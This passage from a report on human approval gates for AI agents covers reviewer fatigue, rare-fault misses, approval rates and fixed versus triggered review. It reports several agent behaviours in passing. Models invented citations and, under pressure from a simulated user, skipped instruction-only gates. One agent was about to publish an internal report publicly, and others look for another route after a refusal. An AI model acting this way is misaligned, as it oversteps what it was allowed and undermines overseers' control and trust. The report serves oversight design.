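People who answered 18 requests did at least as well as those who answered 10, which isn't surprising because a session of about 11 minutes is too short for much fatigue. The result for standing rules was weak. Participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put the decision off. When the requests came, they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked every time. Perhaps having written a rule made a request seem already vetted, but the experiment can't show why. The groups also weren't fully random, because some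 later recruits all went into the standing-rules group.

Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, but a reviewer who feels in control may still let most of the bad requests through.

### Missed rare faults

Even a rested reviewer misses more faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic laboratory experiment, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

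Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same gap among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. About 1 percent of the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

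The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists knew the later session was a study, and their decisions there affected no patients, which if anything should have made them less careful. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20 percent, against 27 percent in the study), though the difference could be chance.

That pattern suggests that when faults are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a fault, rather than seeing less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this change of threshold as a consistent finding, and it affects how a team should train its reviewers. In several experiments the paper reviews, the effect appeared or grew when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people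 come to expect no faults. A short burst of fault-heavy cases, with feedback, made them more willing to report faults afterwards.

A research gate has the same problem when the steps before it work well. If automatic checks cut the share of flawed plans from 30 percent to 1 percent, a reviewer with a 70 percent catch rate saves $5.60 per plan instead of $168, and the catch rate will probably fall too. The size of the effect may differ from that in these studies, which tested people on spotting things in images, because reading an experiment plan takes more reasoning. But a reviewer who has approved 99 sound plans has the same reason to expect the next one to be sound.

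The low-prevalence effect affects trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known faults did not improve detection over having a second person read each image. Planted faults are still useful for measuring a reviewer's catch rate, which a team needs to calculate the gate's value.

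### What a high approval rate shows

Suppose 1,000 requests reach a gate and 30 are flawed. A careful reviewer rejects only those 30. A careless one rejects 30 at random and catches about one flaw. Both approve 97 percent of requests, as Claude Code's users do. The approval rate shows how often the gate changes anything, and therefore how much waiting it causes for each rejection, but not whether the reviewer rejects the right requests.

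A high approval rate can also mean that teams prepare well, as companies do before the FDA reviews a first trial, or that reviewers have changed how they oversee the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps instead of 5, so they seem to have replaced some gates with monitoring.

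Careless approvals are a particular risk for a system such as SmartPause, which asks for approval less often as a person approves more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

A team needs information from outside the gate to tell careful approval from careless approval. It can plant errors, rerun a sample of approved work, or compare the time a reviewer spent with the length of the material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, and whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim at the same time. It recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone who benefits from approval make the decision.

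### Paper Pilot's eight gates

*Paper Pilot*, published in August 2026, has the most human gates of any automated system in the table. One person, the manuscript's owner, makes every decision. Each gate comes with written no-pass criteria, and each decision goes into a log.

| Gate | Examples of what blocks it |
|---|---|
| Scope | Undefined journal, unclear field |
| Literature | Unsupported source, missing publication details |
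| Method | Unverified detail of how the work was done |
| Evidence | Missing data, a figure nobody can trace |
| Claims | Fabricated result, a claim that goes too far |
| Reviewer override | AI reviewer's advice conflicts with the evidence |
| Section | Unresolved placeholder, citation gap |
| Final release | Unapproved section, incomplete references |

Unlike the other research systems, Paper Pilot starts from results that the researcher supplies, so its gates can't prevent a bad experiment. Most of them serve the same purpose as the interpretation and adoption gates in the lung-scan project. By the rule above, their value depends on the harm that a false claim would do after publication.

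Eight gates also require more than eight decisions. The section gate applies to each section separately, and the owner, who also wants the paper published, has to check the classification of every substantive claim. In a manuscript with 60 claims, the claims gate alone requires 60 judgments, enough to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

The team tested the drafting rules but not the gates. In the main experiment, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, wrote related-work sections on six subtopics. The team gave each model four real papers, which supported only four of the subtopics, and told it to cite something for all six. A program then checked every citation against the preprint server's records, so no language model judged the results.

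When rules limited GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini to the supplied papers and told them to mark gaps, the models made up none of 168 citations and marked 88 of 90 gaps. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 made up 34 of 135 citations (25 percent), and GPT-4o mini made up none but wrote confident, uncited text on all the unsupported subtopics. This is good evidence for the rules on this task, but newer models may invent fewer citations without them, so the benefit could be smaller today.

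The same rules worked less well on other tasks, in smaller tests that the team calls preliminary. When asked to polish an approved paragraph, the models still strengthened or altered its claims in about 60 percent of cases, down from 100 percent. In another test, a simulated user insisted that the editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then supplied unsupported citations for 26 of 36 gaps, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24.

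That last test exposes a weakness in Paper Pilot. Its gates exist only as instructions to a language model, so an impatient owner can persuade some models to skip them. A software check that blocks assembly of any manuscript with an open placeholder, much as entrance criteria work in engineering reviews, would be harder to bypass.

Nobody has tested what Paper Pilot's eight human decisions add. The team reports no trial with real authors, no comparison with fewer gates and no measure of the owner's workload. Paper Pilot shows how to write down what a gate should block, but it provides no evidence that eight is a good number of gates.

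### Fixed gates and triggered gates

All of Paper Pilot's gates come at fixed points. A pipeline can instead stop only when something triggers a review, such as high cost, an irreversible step or the system's own uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approving every action is "already showing strain". The alternatives it lists include reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, which is a fixed gate. They also include two triggered gates, flagging irreversible actions and having agents report uncertainty.

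Fixed gates are predictable. If each project needs a decision at launch and another at adoption, reviewers can set aside time and the team knows what to prepare. An agent can't avoid a fixed gate by seeming confident or by splitting a job into small parts. Fixed gates also come at the same point whatever the results look like, which matters when someone should approve a plan before seeing any estimates.

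Gates that every project must pass also leave a better record than triggered gates. If every project needs a signed launch decision, an auditor can immediately see when one is missing. If a triggered gate has no entry, either nothing needed review or the trigger failed, and the auditor can't tell which from the record. The launch constraint on the space shuttle's O-rings was a triggered flag, and nothing in the paperwork for Challenger's review showed that it was missing.

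Triggered gates direct reviewers' attention to outputs that are likely to be flawed, and the screening studies strengthen the case for them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are flawed. If the radiologists' error rates carried over, a reviewer who read everything would miss 30 percent of the flaws and catch 7. Now suppose a trigger picks out 16 outputs, 8 of them flawed. With half of these outputs flawed, the reviewer's miss rate would fall to 12 percent. The reviewer would still catch 7 flaws but would read only 16 outputs instead of 1,000. A trigger that picked out 16 outputs with only 4 of the flaws among them would save just as much reading but let more than twice as many flaws through.

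Each kind of trigger suits a different kind of error. A cost trigger is the easiest to apply, because software can read the cost from a job request, but it protects only the budget.

Irreversibility is the best trigger for a gate when the main danger is harm outside the project. The formula then justifies a review even when flaws are rare, because the harm avoided is so large. Anthropic's automatic check targets commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action.

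Irreversible steps are difficult to recognise. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one type of action, the program let through 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped. Passing its uncertain cases to a person cut that to 11 percent but raised unnecessary stops from 4 to 7 percent.

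The program's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. Its confidence fell below the threshold for asking a person on only 3 of 120 tools, although it labeled about half of a set of deliberately difficult tools differently when it ran again. Uncertainty is therefore the weakest trigger for human review when used alone.

A refusal also has to cover more than the request that prompted it. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes practitioners whose agents look for another path after a refusal. If a reviewer refuses to let the lung-scan agent send patients' scans to one outside service, the refusal should cover every outside service, or the agent may try the next one.

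For that project, the rule supports two fixed gates and one trigger. Experiment launch gets a fixed gate because most of the spending comes after it and many flaws are already visible in the code. Adoption gets one because the potential harm to patients outweighs the burden of any review, and the reviewer should be someone who won't benefit from approval. Any transfer of patient data triggers a review, whatever the stage. Choosing the problem takes a few minutes if the proposals arrive together, so a third fixed gate there adds little work. Interpretation can be reviewed at the adoption gate if only people read the result, but it needs its own gate if the pipeline bases its next experiments on its own findings.
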